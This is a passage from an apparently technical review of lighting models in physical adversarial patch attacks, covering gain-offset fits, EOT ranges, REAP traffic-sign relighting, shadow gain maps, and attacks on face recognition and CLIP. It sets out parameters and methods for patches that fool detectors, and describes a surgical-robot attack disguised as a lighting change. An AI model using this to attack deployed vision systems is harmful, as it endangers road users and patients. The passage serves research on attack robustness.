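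A gain of 0.87 and an offset of 0.13 suit only this set of colours. A pattern made of the two darker patches would need a gain of 0.72 and an offset of 0.18, and one made of the two brighter patches would need 0.96 and 0.06. The right values for the same glare therefore depend on the pattern, which the optimiser changes at every step. EOT also usually draws α and β independently, whereas glare lowers the gain as it raises the offset. The ranges for the turtle include the right pair, but also a great many pairs that no glare would produce.

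A model with a gain and no offset does much worse because multiplying black by any number leaves it black, so the model cannot represent black ink turning grey in the sun. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), which attacks traffic-light detectors, has this limitation because it models lighting with a single brightness factor. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) has it too. It multiplies the pattern by one random factor, adds noise and clips the result, but the noise averages zero and so cannot replace an offset.

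Gamma correction has a similar limitation. *GRAPHITE* (2020), which generates physical attack patterns automatically, raised each stored value to a random power to imitate changes of light. But 0 and 1 stay the same at any power, so a pure blue of (0, 0, 255), or (0, 0, 1) when scaled, never changes, however strong the simulated sun. In field tests, a blue area of the printed pattern looked very different from its digital version, and the attack worked better indoors than outdoors. The researchers suspected both poorly modelled sun glare and the difficulty of printing blue, but their tests did not separate the two. An offset of 0.1 would at least have made that blue paler.

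All of this assumes that the sheen is even. A later section deals with light that varies across the pattern.

### Fitting brightness, contrast and gamma

The gain and offset in the table come from a least-squares fit, which minimizes the sum of squared errors. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for three simple lighting models. In its notation, i is a pixel's value in the clean image, i' is its value in the changed image, and E is the mean over all pixels in a batch. The last two columns below apply the formulas to the four glare patches.

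| Model | Rule | Estimate | Result for the glare patches | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | i' = k × i | k = E[i × i'] / E[i²] | k = 1.06 | 0.12 |
| Contrast | i' = k × i + q | k = Cov(i, i') / Var(i); q = E[i'] − k × E[i] | k = 0.87, q = 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Gamma | i' = i^r | r = E[log i × log i'] / E[(log i)²] | r = 0.72 | 0.06 |

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two images vary together, and Var is the variance of the clean image. Jin and colleagues add a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. They fit brightness and contrast separately in each colour channel and gamma once for all three. The gamma formula minimises the error in the logarithms of the values, so it gives dark pixels extra weight.

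Their purpose has little to do with printed patterns. They study surgical robots that act on a video stream, and assume that an attacker can alter the stream as it crosses the network. A small neural network generates a change Δ for each frame. During training it pays a penalty of

‖i + Δ − T(i)‖²

where T(i) is the clean frame after the brightness, contrast or gamma change that best matches the altered one. The penalty is small when the altered frame looks like the clean frame under different lighting, so that a supervising surgeon might take the attack for an ordinary change of light. EOT works the other way round. It draws the gain and offset first, and the pattern has to survive them.

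In laboratory tests, the disruptive form of the attack made all three robot policies fail every trial on two practice tasks, removing foam fragments and placing a stitch. Without an attack, they had succeeded in 50% to 90% of trials, though there were only ten trials per condition. The penalty only pulls the altered frame towards T(i), and the remaining difference, which can vary from pixel to pixel, could be causing the failures. The result therefore does not show that a gain and offset alone can make these policies fail.

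### Why researchers keep the model

The gain-and-offset model suits EOT well because passing gradients back through it takes only one multiplication per pixel value. Applying the model also takes little compute. An RGB patch of 300 by 300 pixels needs 270,000 multiplications and as many additions, while a classifier such as Inception v3 needs billions of operations per image.

The gain-and-offset model also needs only two random numbers per view, or six with separate color channels. *The Outline of Deception* uses only four simulated views per step, and reports that more views would improve robustness but increase computation proportionally. Over thousands of steps, four views at a time can cover a range of gains quite well, but not the possible shadows on a sign, which differ in position, shape, depth and softness. The model also requires no photographs, 3D model of the street or knowledge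 of the camera.

Even when the attack succeeds, the gain-and-offset model is so crude that the designer has to prepare for many colour changes that never occur, which can make the pattern more visible than necessary. Athalye and colleagues predicted that a better printer, or a finer model of the colours it can make, would have let them use a fainter pattern.

Wide ranges can also prevent the optimiser from converging. Sayles and colleagues report that this happened when they used EOT over widely varying room light for their LED attack. They computed separate light signals for different levels of room light and switched between them, which is not possible with a printed sticker.

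### The ranges that researchers sample

Papers that use the model choose quite different ranges for the gain and offset. *CapGen* (2024) generates patches that blend into their surroundings. *Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025) tests patches that make a classifier overlook people. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) places patches in 3D reconstructions of real scenes to find the viewpoints from which the patches work. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) covers vehicles seen from the air and simulates weather as well as light.

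In the table, × marks a multiplier and ± an amount either side of zero.

| Work | Date | Brightness | Contrast, colour and gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, flat images | 2018 | ±0.05 | none |
| Athalye and colleagues, printed objects | 2018 | ×0.5–2.0 and ±0.15 | each channel ×0.7–1.3 and ±0.15 |
| Sayles and colleagues | 2020 | ×0.8–1.2 | each channel ×0.7–1.3 and ±0.2 |
| *CapGen* | December 2024 | ×0.9–1.1 | contrast ×0.8–1.2 |
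| *Fool the Stoplight* | June 2025 | ×0.4–1.6 | none |
| Cools and colleagues | September 2025 | ±0.1 | contrast ×0.8–1.2 |
| *The Outline of Deception* | December 2025 | ×0.8–1.2 | contrast ×0.9–1.1 |
| Yuan and Zhang, default setting | May 2026 | ×0.75–1.25 | contrast and colour ×0.75–1.25, gamma 0.8–1.2 |
| *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* | June 2026 | ×0–1 to darken, ×1–2 to brighten | separate snow, rain and fog effects |

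The narrowest multiplier range, in *CapGen*, is about 0.8 to 1.2 times the original brightness. The range in the aerial study extends down to zero, where the image is black and no pattern can have any effect. A claim of robustness "under varying illumination" can therefore mean very different things in two of these papers.

The numbers also apply to different parts of the image. The aerial study scales the patch and background together, which simulates a change of exposure. Scaling only the patch simulates one that is lit differently from its surroundings or printed too dark.

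Hardly any of these ranges are based on a reported measurement. Sayles and colleagues come closest, calling their colour transformations "experimentally-determined", but they publish no data from the experiments, and their gain of 0.7 to 1.3 per channel is the same range that Athalye and colleagues had used two years earlier. The traffic-light study took its transformations, including the brightness factor, from an earlier paper. The others state their ranges without measurements.

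Yuan and Zhang compared their reconstructions with photographs of real patches in seven scenes, and the success rates agreed closely. But they varied viewpoint, distance and framing, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether 0.75 to 1.25 is the right range for light. They also tried a weaker version of EOT with brightness, contrast and colour between 0.95 and 1.05. That version narrowed the rotations, shifts and scaling too, so it cannot isolate the effect of the lighting range.

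Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020) offer weak evidence in *Natural AE* that the choice of illumination settings can matter. They printed three altered stop signs and photographed each from 45 positions indoors and 45 outdoors. Two signs fooled the detector more often outdoors (in 36 photographs against 26, and 37 against 32), while the third did so more often indoors (33 against 27). They attribute the exception to a small setting for the illumination change, which they say adapted that sign to dim light. But the difference is only six photographs, the signs differed in other settings too, and the paper gives no numerical ranges for its brightness and contrast changes.

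Settling the question requires working out from photographs which gains and offsets real light produces, as Hingun and colleagues did for thousands of traffic signs in their REAP benchmark.

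## Testing linear relighting on photographs of traffic signs

The street photographs in REAP contain signs whose standard colours are known, so Hingun and colleagues did not have to guess a range for the gain and offset. Their software compares a photographed stop sign, for example, with a clean digital drawing of the standard design to estimate how the light and camera changed its colours. It then applies the same change to a digital patch before pasting the patch onto the sign.

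The benchmark covers 14,651 signs in 8,433 photographs from Mapillary Vistas, a public collection of street scenes from around the world. The original version, REAP-S, sorts the signs into 11 classes by shape and size. In a 2023 revision, Hingun and colleagues added a second version, now called REAP, which uses the 100 most common sign types.

### Reading the gain and offset off a sign

The affine rule v' = αv + β has two unknowns, so two known points determine it. Values in the digital drawing run from 0 to 1, while values in the photographed sign nearly always span a narrower range. If 0 maps to the sign's darkest value and 1 to its lightest, then β is the darkest value and α is the lightest value minus the darkest.

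A glint or a speck of dirt could spoil a fit that relies on the most extreme pixels. The percentile method therefore sets β to a low percentile of the sign's pixel values and α to the difference between β and the matching high percentile. Hingun and colleagues chose the 20th and 80th percentiles, which they write as p = 0.2.

Suppose these percentiles are 0.15 and 0.55. Then β = 0.15 and α = 0.40, so a patch value of 0.9 becomes 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.15 = 0.51, and a patch value of 0.1 becomes 0.19. The difference between the two values shrinks from 0.8 in the digital file to 0.32 on the sign.

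The method pools the red, green and blue values of all the pixels before taking percentiles. A stop sign contains no black, but the low green and blue values of its red paint supply the dark end of the range. If each channel had its own percentiles, both red percentiles would be high on a stop sign and both green percentiles would usually be low, so every patch would come out nearly plain red. Pooling avoids this, but because all three channels share one α and β, the method cannot tint the patch to match orange light.

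The percentile fit works poorly on signs that are mostly one pale colour. If black lettering covers only a tenth of a white sign, the 20th and 80th percentiles both fall on white paint, so the gain is close to zero and any patch turns into a nearly blank pale rectangle. A smaller p would prevent this but would let more stray pixels into the fit.

After relighting the patch, the software warps it to match the sign's angle and replaces the pixels underneath. Every step has usable derivatives, so an attacker can also optimise a patch through the renderer.

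### Forty-four pairs of photographs

To check the colours of their rendered patches, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 real signs, one for each REAP-S class, in four scenes with different lighting. In each scene they photographed every sign with and without a physical patch, which made 44 pairs. For each pair they rendered the digital patch onto the photograph without one and compared the result with the photograph of the real patch. They marked the corners of the real patch by hand, so that a misplaced rendering would not count as a lighting error.

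The measure is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The test compared three kinds of rule, fitted in different colour spaces, for eight combinations in all. (HSV describes a colour by its hue, saturation and brightness.)

| Rule | What it matches | RGB | HSV | LAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | two percentiles, with a straight line | 0.110 | 0.227 | 0.652 |
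| Polynomial | sign pixels one by one, with a polynomial of degree 0 to 3 | 0.113 | 0.118 | 0.161 |
| Colour transfer | the mean and spread of the values | – | 0.117 | 0.184 |

The straight line in RGB had the lowest error, but it beat the RGB polynomial by only 0.003, while the errors varied between pairs with a standard deviation of about 0.034, so the two are better treated as tied. Each figure is the best result from a sweep of settings on the same 44 pairs, which makes every method look slightly better than it is. The sweep covered 24 settings for the polynomial in each colour space, so if anything it favoured the polynomial.

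The tie still supports the affine model. Quadratic and cubic rules can follow a camera's tone curve, but none of those in the RGB sweep had an error below 0.113. If curvature caused much of the error on these signs, at least one of these rules should have done better than the affine model.

The curves may also not have performed best because each rule is fitted to the sign and then applied to the patch. Most signs have only two or three colours, which give little information about the shape of a curve between them, whereas an adversarial patch has many in-between colours. A cubic could therefore do badly on the patch even if the camera's response was curved. The test shows which rule is best to fit to a traffic sign, which is the practical question for a benchmark, but it does not show that the relationship between light and pixel values is linear.

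The RMSE of 0.110 is also fairly large, at about 28 levels out of 255. The even sheen in the previous section's example left errors of at most five levels. The RMSE includes the rule's lighting errors and any errors from printing, blur, sensor noise or marking the corners, and the test does not separate them.

All eight rules treat every pixel of the patch alike, so the test compares straight lines with curves but does not show how much better a rule that varied across the patch would have done. The photographs show flat signs in only four scenes, without systematic variation in shadows. An average over the patch can also hide a local failure. If a shadow lowers one eighth of a patch from 0.6 to 0.3 and the rendering misses it but is otherwise perfect, the RMSE is 0.106, almost the same as the reported average.

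### What relighting does to attack success

Hingun and colleagues then varied how they rendered the patches to see how much each part of the rendering mattered. The table gives the mean average precision (mAP) of two detectors on the patched signs, where a lower mAP means a stronger attack.

| How the patch is rendered | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF |
|---|---|---|
| Full perspective, relighting with p = 0.2 | 53.2 | 47.4 |
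| Patch only shifted and scaled, same relighting | 49.9 | 46.0 |
| Full perspective, no relighting | 39.3 | 30.6 |
| Full perspective, relighting with p = 0.05 | 47.4 | 41.7 |
| Full perspective, relighting with p = 0.3 | 53.3 | 50.4 |

Without relighting, the attack success rate (ASR) rose by 14 points on Faster R-CNN and 23 points on YOLOF. Simplifying the geometry made much less difference. Removing relighting had the larger effect on both detectors in all 11 classes of sign.

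The worked example shows why. The sign's main colours run from 0.15 to 0.55, while a patch without relighting keeps its full range from 0 to 1. The patch looks lit from behind, and the detector receives every contrast the attacker designed at full strength.

This comparison somewhat understates the effect of geometry. The simplest geometric version omits only the tilt and still puts the patch in the right place at roughly the right size, while "no relighting" removes the lighting correction altogether. Hingun and colleagues rank patch position and lighting together as the most important factors, ahead of perspective.

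Raising the setting p from 0.05 to 0.3 moves the two percentiles closer together, which shrinks the gain and weakens the patch. This raises mAP by 5.9 points for Faster R-CNN and 8.7 for YOLOF, a larger effect than simplifying the geometry has. Hingun and colleagues chose p = 0.2 because it gave the lowest error on the 44 pairs, so the benchmark's figures for attack strength depend partly on those pairs.

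Pixel error also predicts attack strength imperfectly. The colour transfer and polynomial rules in HSV had nearly the same RMSE, at 0.117 and 0.118, but Faster R-CNN scored 49.0 with the first and 52.3 with the second. Detectors are more sensitive to some pixel errors than others, and an error that changes the patch's contrast may affect them more than one of the same size scattered over the surface.

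Earlier digital evaluations often left relighting out. To imitate them, Hingun and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark. It takes one clean drawing of each sign, rotates it by up to 15 degrees and pastes it at a random position on a background photograph. The confidence cut-offs were set so that detectors missed about the same share of unpatched signs in both benchmarks. These are the success rates for the small patch, 10 inches square:

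| Detector | Synthetic signs | REAP-S |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |

The missing lighting step probably explains only part of why synthetic tests overestimate attacks, although Hingun and colleagues give it as the explanation. If the relighting test used the same small patch, lighting accounts for less than half of the gap on each detector, 14 of the 34 points on Faster R-CNN and 23 of the 50 on YOLOF. The synthetic signs also differ from real ones in their clean paint, their size in the image and their lack of tilt.

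No fixed reduction would correct the synthetic figures either, because their gap from the REAP-S figures differs by sign class. On Faster R-CNN, the synthetic test gave 98.8% for circular signs and 99.9% for small diamonds, while REAP-S gave 26.2% and 89.1%.

REAP-S is also a simulation, though a better one. REAP's backgrounds are captured but its patches are rendered, although Yuan and Zhang group it with benchmarks of real captures. The comparison of the 44 pairs tested the colours of the patches, not whether the real patches fooled a detector as often as the rendered ones. "Overstated" therefore means overstated relative to a simulation whose lighting has had one modest check against photographs.

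### Why random jitter did not help

Although lighting matters a great deal, preparing for it gained the attacker little in tests by Hingun and colleagues. They added random colour changes (colour jitter) while optimising the patches, as EOT does. They used three strengths, and the strongest, 0.3, would by the usual convention mean multipliers between 0.7 and 1.3. Faster R-CNN missed 15.4% of the signs in the 100-class benchmark without jitter and between 15.5% and 16.1% with it. For two detectors hardened by training on patched images, the miss rate changed by at most 1.1 points. Adding random noise did no better than jitter.

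The two results are compatible. The relighting test changed the light under which the patch was evaluated, while the jitter test changed how the attacker optimized the patch for changes in lighting. A printed patch has values between 0 and 1, so after relighting they must lie between β and α + β, or between 0.15 and 0.55 in the worked example. EOT can find the most effective pattern within that range, but it cannot restore the lost contrast.

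The attacker may also have had enough lighting variation already. Hingun and colleagues optimised each patch on photographs held out from the benchmark, five per class for REAP and 50 for REAP-S. Since the renderer can run during optimisation, these photographs probably exposed the patches to real gains and offsets, so jitter would have added little. Patches optimised on synthetic signs did worse, which fits this explanation. They fooled the hardened Faster R-CNN on 2.7% of REAP-S signs, against 5.1% for patches optimised on the real photographs. But synthetic signs differ from real photographs in more than lighting, and both rates are very low.

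A third possibility is that these patches, like most of the images that Kurakin and colleagues tested, were not very sensitive to moderate changes in brightness in the first place.

Hingun and colleagues also optimised a separate patch for each sign, using its exact angle, position and lighting, which no real attacker would know in advance. Success against the hardened Faster R-CNN rose from 5.1% to 16.0%. The optimisation took so much computation that they ran only 100 steps instead of 1,000, so perfect preparation could raise the success rate further.

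A simple experiment would separate these explanations by optimising patches without relighting, adding jitter to half of them, and testing both halves under each sign's fitted lighting. If jitter helped in this test, the real gains in the original training photographs would be the likely reason it had no effect before.

### Newer tests, with and without a lighting measurement

Yuan and Zhang came closest to a physical check of attack success measured on rendered images. In seven scenes, they compared photographs of real patches with their AdvScene reconstructions, which use 3D Gaussian splatting to represent each scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs. They rendered the reconstructions from the same camera positions as the photographs and ran both sets of images through the same classifier.

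Over all views, the physical patches succeeded 45.26% of the time and the rendered ones 45.96%. The usual shortcut, which warps the flat patch and pastes it into the image, succeeded 51.72% of the time.

The agreement is weaker at some distances and angles than it is overall. Within a metre and at angles of 45 degrees or more, the physical patch succeeded only 0.19% of the time. AdvScene gave 0% and the pasted patch 59.85%, so AdvScene was far closer to the physical result. Beyond three metres and nearly face on, the physical patch succeeded 24.70% of the time, and the pasted patch (13.89%) came closer to this than AdvScene (42.17%). Yuan and Zhang therefore concentrate on near and medium distances in the rest of their study.

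AdvScene has no lighting model to test. It trains the inserted patch to match the digital attack image in one view, and Yuan and Zhang list lighting changes, shadows and surface reflectance among the factors they leave out. They report pixel errors, such as an average difference of 0.101 between the rendered patch and the digital one, but unlike Hingun and colleagues, they do not compare the rendered patch with a photograph of the printed patch.

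Even so, in near face-on views AdvScene came within about four points of the physical rate without any relighting. That seems inconsistent with the 14 and 23 points in REAP. The most likely reason is a difference in the photographs. Close-range photographs of a book or a laptop are usually well exposed, with a gain near 1, whereas street cameras photograph signs in widely varying light. The tasks also differ, since AdvScene's physical test used a classifier and a chosen wrong label. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

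Yuan and Zhang also found that most of EOT's benefit comes from geometric changes. This doesn't contradict REAP, because they compared geometry, blur and camera degradation separately but did not test brightness and contrast changes alone.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) varied the lighting in a physical test for *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, which compares 11 defences. They printed 30 kinds of patch designed to hide people from a detector and took 540 frames with a phone, at five light levels, three distances and a wide range of angles. As the light grew stronger, the attacks weakened and the defences worked better.

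Patches appear stronger in dim light, which is interesting but says little about the affine model. The light levels are numbered 1 to 5 without a measurement in physical units, so no one can work out the corresponding gain. The study used 18 frames per patch for 15 combinations of light and distance, so it cannot have tried every combination of light, distance and angle. Detectors also tend to detect people less well in the dark. Zheng and colleagues plot average precision, so the dim light alone could explain part of the patches' apparent strength.

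The same problem arises with simulated weather. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026), in *ALLUDE*, built an evaluation system on a video-game engine, with clear skies at noon, dusk and night and three strengths each of rain and fog. They sampled 100 of 5,400 possible test set-ups, and the detector missed the object in 14 of them even without an attack. They object to pasting patches onto finished images because the patches do not respond to the light in the scene, so their system puts the pattern on the object before the engine lights it. Three published camouflage patterns for vehicles all became less effective when the weather and camera path varied.

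Phute and colleagues measure how well attacks work but not whether the simulated light is accurate. The engine they use applies the sRGB brightness curve automatically on Windows, but on a Linux server without a display it saves values proportional to light, so a mid-grey that should be stored as 0.74 is stored as 0.5. They correct for this, but in a study that compared only success rates, such an error could easily be mistaken for a property of the attack.

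Two recent aerial studies show how hard it is to infer a lighting error from success rates. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, the type of patch that did best in digital tests was generally not the best on real vehicles. Lighting, vehicle, location and motion all varied between the physical tests, so lighting is only one possible cause of the change in ranking. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) compared a simulated success rate of 0.121, for a camera looking almost straight down, with physical tests on a diecast model car under indoor light, which could only put an upper bound of 0.133 on the rate. The two figures are consistent, but the sample was too small to reveal a gap of ordinary size. If there is a gap, the tests could not show whether the simulated lighting, the printer or the model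 car caused it.

Comparing a rendering with a photograph pixel by pixel avoids much of this, because every pair of images yields thousands of measurements instead of one success or failure. *WildRelight* (2026) does this for general outdoor scenes without adversarial patches. It tests AI systems that predict from one photograph how a scene would look in different light, and scores them by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, where higher is better. RGB↔X, a generative model trained on synthetic scenes, scored 15.87 dB (an RMSE of roughly 0.16), and a stronger one, DiffusionRenderer, scored 22.81 dB (roughly 0.07). Further training on real photographs improved DiffusionRenderer by 2.67 dB on scenes not used in training, which cuts the RMSE by about a quarter.

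The 0.110 for REAP's two-number rule falls between the results for the generative models, but the comparison is very loose because the tasks differ. REAP's rule recolours a small flat patch using the sign around it, while the generative models have to relight whole streets and trees, including shadows that move.

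## Light that varies across the pattern

The lighting rules that Hingun and colleagues compared on traffic signs all treat every pixel of a patch alike. A tree beside the road does not, because its shadow may cover only half the sign. Uneven light takes a separate gain, and sometimes a separate offset, for each point p of the pattern:

v'(p) = α(p) × v(p) + β(p)

The values α(p) form a gain map. A shadow lowers the gain inside its outline, a lamp off to one side makes it fall gradually across the pattern, and a spotlight raises it in one place. A shiny highlight adds light instead of multiplying it, so it needs a local offset β(p). The global affine lighting model is the special case in which α and β are the same at every point.

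### A patch half in shadow

If a plain grey patch has a gain of 1.0 on the left half and 0.4 on the right, the single gain that minimises the squared error is the average, 0.7. This gain is 0.3 too low on the lit half, making it too dark, and 0.3 too high on the shaded half, making it too bright. If the grey has a value of 0.6, the camera stores 0.6 on the left and 0.24 on the right, while the single-gain rule predicts 0.42 for both, an error of 0.18. Adding an offset does not help, because a plain grey gives the rule only one input value and therefore only one output value.

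A patterned patch gives the same gain of 0.7 and offset of 0, as long as both halves contain the same mix of dark and light. If they don't, the fit can look better than it is. Suppose the lit half is a uniform 0.9 and the shaded half a uniform 0.5, which the shadow lowers to 0.2. A gain of 1.75 and an offset of −0.675 reproduce both values exactly, although no light behaves like that. The next change to the pattern breaks the fit.

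Gradual changes are easier to approximate with a single gain. If the gain falls linearly from 1.0 to 0.4 across the patch, the best single gain is still 0.7, but the error reaches 0.3 only at the two ends and is zero in the middle. The root mean square error is 0.17, against 0.30 for the sharp shadow.

Unlike uniform dimming, a shadow can reverse which of two areas is brighter. Neighbouring squares of a fine check usually lie on the same side of the shadow's edge, so the brighter one stays brighter. A pattern optimised over many shadows should therefore rely less on contrasts between its distant parts, though this is a prediction, not a measured result.

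A gain of 0.4 is ordinary for a shadow. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured 400 images from a collection of photographs with labelled shadows, using the LAB colour space, which separates lightness from two colour channels. Lightness in the shadows averaged 0.43 of its value outside them, while the colour channels averaged 0.99 and 0.90. For a light grey surface, a lightness ratio of 0.43 corresponds to a gain of about 0.41 on stored values, or roughly a seventh of the light. The average is rough, since the shaded and unshaded areas of a photograph may show different surfaces, but the gain is still far below the range of 0.8 to 1.2 that several EOT papers sample for the whole pattern.

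### One random gain, and the objection to it

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Random Transformation of Image Brightness for Adversarial Attack*, multiplied the whole image by one random factor between 1/16 and 1 in about half of the optimisation steps. Images optimised against one network often fail to fool another, and their aim was to improve this transfer, which has little to do with lighting. Random darkening helps by keeping the optimiser from exploiting quirks of the first network. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, images built against Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 71.4% of the time, compared with 48.1% for the same attack without darkening.

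The factor only darkens, and its lower end is extreme, since multiplying stored values by 1/16 corresponds to about a 450th of the light. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the finished images still work under different lighting.

Singh and colleagues, who attack face recognition, objected that Yang and colleagues had assumed only linear brightness changes and had not tested the attacks under changing brightness or on face recognition. They argued that real brightness changes are non-linear because of the printer, the printing surface, the room light, the camera, and the software that some face recognition systems use to enhance images.

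A printer or a camera mostly makes the relation between old and new values nonlinear, in the same way at every pixel, whereas room light can vary from place to place. Singh and colleagues' method varies the gain across regions but keeps the relation linear within each one, so it addresses only part of their own objection.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* also uses terms loosely. It lists shadows and reflections among the conditions that its training transformations imitate, but its single random brightness factor cannot reproduce a shadow that covers half a jacket.

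### Random rectangles and rising difficulty

In words, the method of Singh and colleagues brightens or darkens the whole image, sometimes changes the adversarial patch by a further random gain, and then changes a randomly placed rectangle by a random gain as well. In symbols, the j-th simulated copy of the image is

v'_j(p) = Y_j × a_j(p) × b_j(p) × v(p)

Here Y_j is a single gain for the whole image, drawn from a normal distribution. The factor a_j(p) equals a gain u inside the patch and 1 elsewhere, and it applies only with probability q. The factor b_j(p) equals u inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere. The gain u is drawn uniformly between a lower and an upper limit. Singh and colleagues use the same symbol for the gains in a_j and b_j, so their software may draw one value and use it for both.

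Suppose Y is 0.9 and u is 0.8 for both the patch and the rectangle. Bare skin then gets a gain of 0.9 outside the rectangle and 0.72 inside it, while the patch gets 0.72 outside and 0.58 inside. A pair of adversarial spectacles that straddles the rectangle's edge therefore has two different gains, much like a patch half in shadow.

Each step of the optimisation uses several such copies, so this is EOT with a gain map as one of the random transformations.

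Singh and colleagues also raise the difficulty gradually, an approach called curriculum learning. Both limits on u start at 1, so at first nothing changes, and two preset functions then move the limits. Every N steps the software also resets the probability of the patch gain:

q = max(0, K − average loss over the last N steps)

The loss falls as the attack improves, so the patch gain is applied more often when the attack is succeeding. K is a constant that depends on the loss function. In their tests, the loss fluctuated most under non-uniform changes, less under a uniform gain and least with no change. They reasoned that these fluctuations keep changing the direction of the search. They acknowledge that having to set the curriculum's starting values carefully by hand may be a weakness.

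Earlier evidence supports the worry about convergence. Wiyatno and Xu (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Textures that Fool Visual Object Tracking*, attacked software that follows an object through a video. When they widened the range of lights in EOT, the optimisation converged much more slowly than under their other settings. Narrowing the range made little difference to the attack's final strength. Sayles and colleagues had similar trouble when they ran EOT over widely varying room light.

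### What the face recognition tests measured

A face recognition network turns each face into a list of numbers and compares the lists. In impersonation, the attacker alters their face so that the network matches it to someone else, and in dodging, so that the network no longer matches it to the attacker. Singh and colleagues tried both goals on four networks with three kinds of pattern (printed-style spectacles, a sticker, and faint noise over the whole face).

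The first row below gives the fraction of their attempts that succeeded for spectacles on ResNet50. The other rows average their published rates over all four networks.

| Pattern and goal | Plain attack | One random gain | Rectangles | Rectangles with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectacles, impersonation, ResNet50 only | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Spectacles, impersonation | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
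| Spectacles, dodging | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Sticker, impersonation | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Sticker, dodging | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Faint noise, impersonation | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Faint noise, dodging | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| All 24 combinations | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Each rate comes from only 100 adversarial images, but the full method beat the single random gain in all 24 combinations, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

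Non-uniform light mattered more for ResNet50 with spectacles than in the rest of the data. Switching from one gain to rectangles added 14 points there, and the curriculum added only 2. Over all 24 combinations, the switch added about 5 points and the curriculum about 7. The uniform gain had already added about 8 over the plain attack. Singh and colleagues did not test the curriculum with a uniform gain, so part of their lead over Yang and colleagues may come from better optimisation rather than a better model of light.

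The test also favours the method, because Singh and colleagues applied the same random transformations used in optimisation 100 times to each finished image. The attacks optimised on rectangles were therefore tested on more rectangles, while the other two attacks had not been optimised on them. The result shows that optimising on rectangles helps when the test also uses rectangles, but it does not show whether rectangles resemble real light.

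The random rectangles have perfectly sharp edges, whereas the edges of real shadows in sunlight are blurred. The sun's disc is about half a degree wide, so the edge of a shadow blurs over roughly a hundredth of the distance to whatever casts it. A card one metre away gives an edge about 1 cm wide, but a branch ten metres away gives one about 9 cm wide, a third of the width of a 10-inch patch. The formula also has no offset, so the rectangles cannot imitate glare.

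When the attacker could not inspect the target network, the advantage nearly disappeared. Singh and colleagues optimised each pattern against one network and tested it on two others. The average success rates over the 24 combinations were 0.20 for the plain attack, 0.22 for one random gain, 0.23 for rectangles and 0.26 for rectangles with the curriculum. The full method beat the single gain in 18 combinations, tied in 3 and lost in 3. When spectacles for impersonation were optimised against ResNet50, the four rates were 0.07, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.08.

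The physical test covered only the spectacles. Singh and colleagues printed the altered faces at nine brightness levels, photographed them from various angles and kept about 20 photographs of each. Their attack's mean success rate (ASR) was 24.67% higher than with the single random gain and 39.96% higher than with the plain attack. They did not publish the underlying rates or state whether these figures are percentage points or relative gains. Relative gains seem more likely, because in the digital test, impersonation with spectacles improved by about 22% and 42% in relative terms. If so, a 24.67% gain would raise a rate of 0.45 to about 0.56.

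A darker print darkens the whole picture at once, so printing at nine brightness levels does not test uneven light. It is close to the uniform change that Singh and colleagues had called too simple. Their attack did better under it, but the test cannot separate the reasons. The attack averaged several simulated copies per step where the published version of the rival method uses one, its whole-image gain did not have to darken, and it had the curriculum. The group did not print anything from the version without the curriculum. Their later physical test, in *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems* (Singh, Araki and Kakizaki, 2022), used two light levels (800 and 1,200 lux) and two colour temperatures (3,000 K and 5,000 K), again with no shadows.

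### Softer light and the sensitivity of vision models

A smoother gain map needs only a few more numbers than a rectangle. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, describe the light in a scene as the sum of N soft spots. Their method, the Illumination Transformation Attack, gives spot i a centre (x_i, y_i), an intensity I_i and a radius r_i, and computes the light at point z as

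F(z) = Σ I_i × exp(−‖z − (x_i, y_i)‖² / (2r_i²))

A spot's light falls to 61% of its peak at one radius from the centre and to 14% at two. Liu and colleagues use three spots with radii of 10 to 50 pixels. They criticise earlier attacks for marking an area as either lit or unlit, which leaves visible seams. The same criticism applies to random rectangles.

They pass the light map to IC-Light, an image generator that redraws a picture under new lighting, instead of multiplying the image by F. Because they cannot trace gradients through IC-Light, they search by trial and error, with 20 candidate lightings in each of 200 rounds, or up to 4,000 redrawn images for each attack. That would be far too slow inside EOT. For a flat printed pattern, the simpler gain map α(z) = 0.4 + 0.6 × exp(−‖z − c‖² / (2r²)) would be enough, where c is the centre of the spot and r is its radius. The gain is 1.0 at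 the centre and about 0.48 two radii away, and every step has usable derivatives.

Liu and colleagues changed only the light and used no printed pattern. They measured how often four versions of CLIP, a network that matches images to text, correctly named the object in 300 photographs.

| Version of CLIP | Original light | Three random spots | Three optimised spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% |
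| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% |
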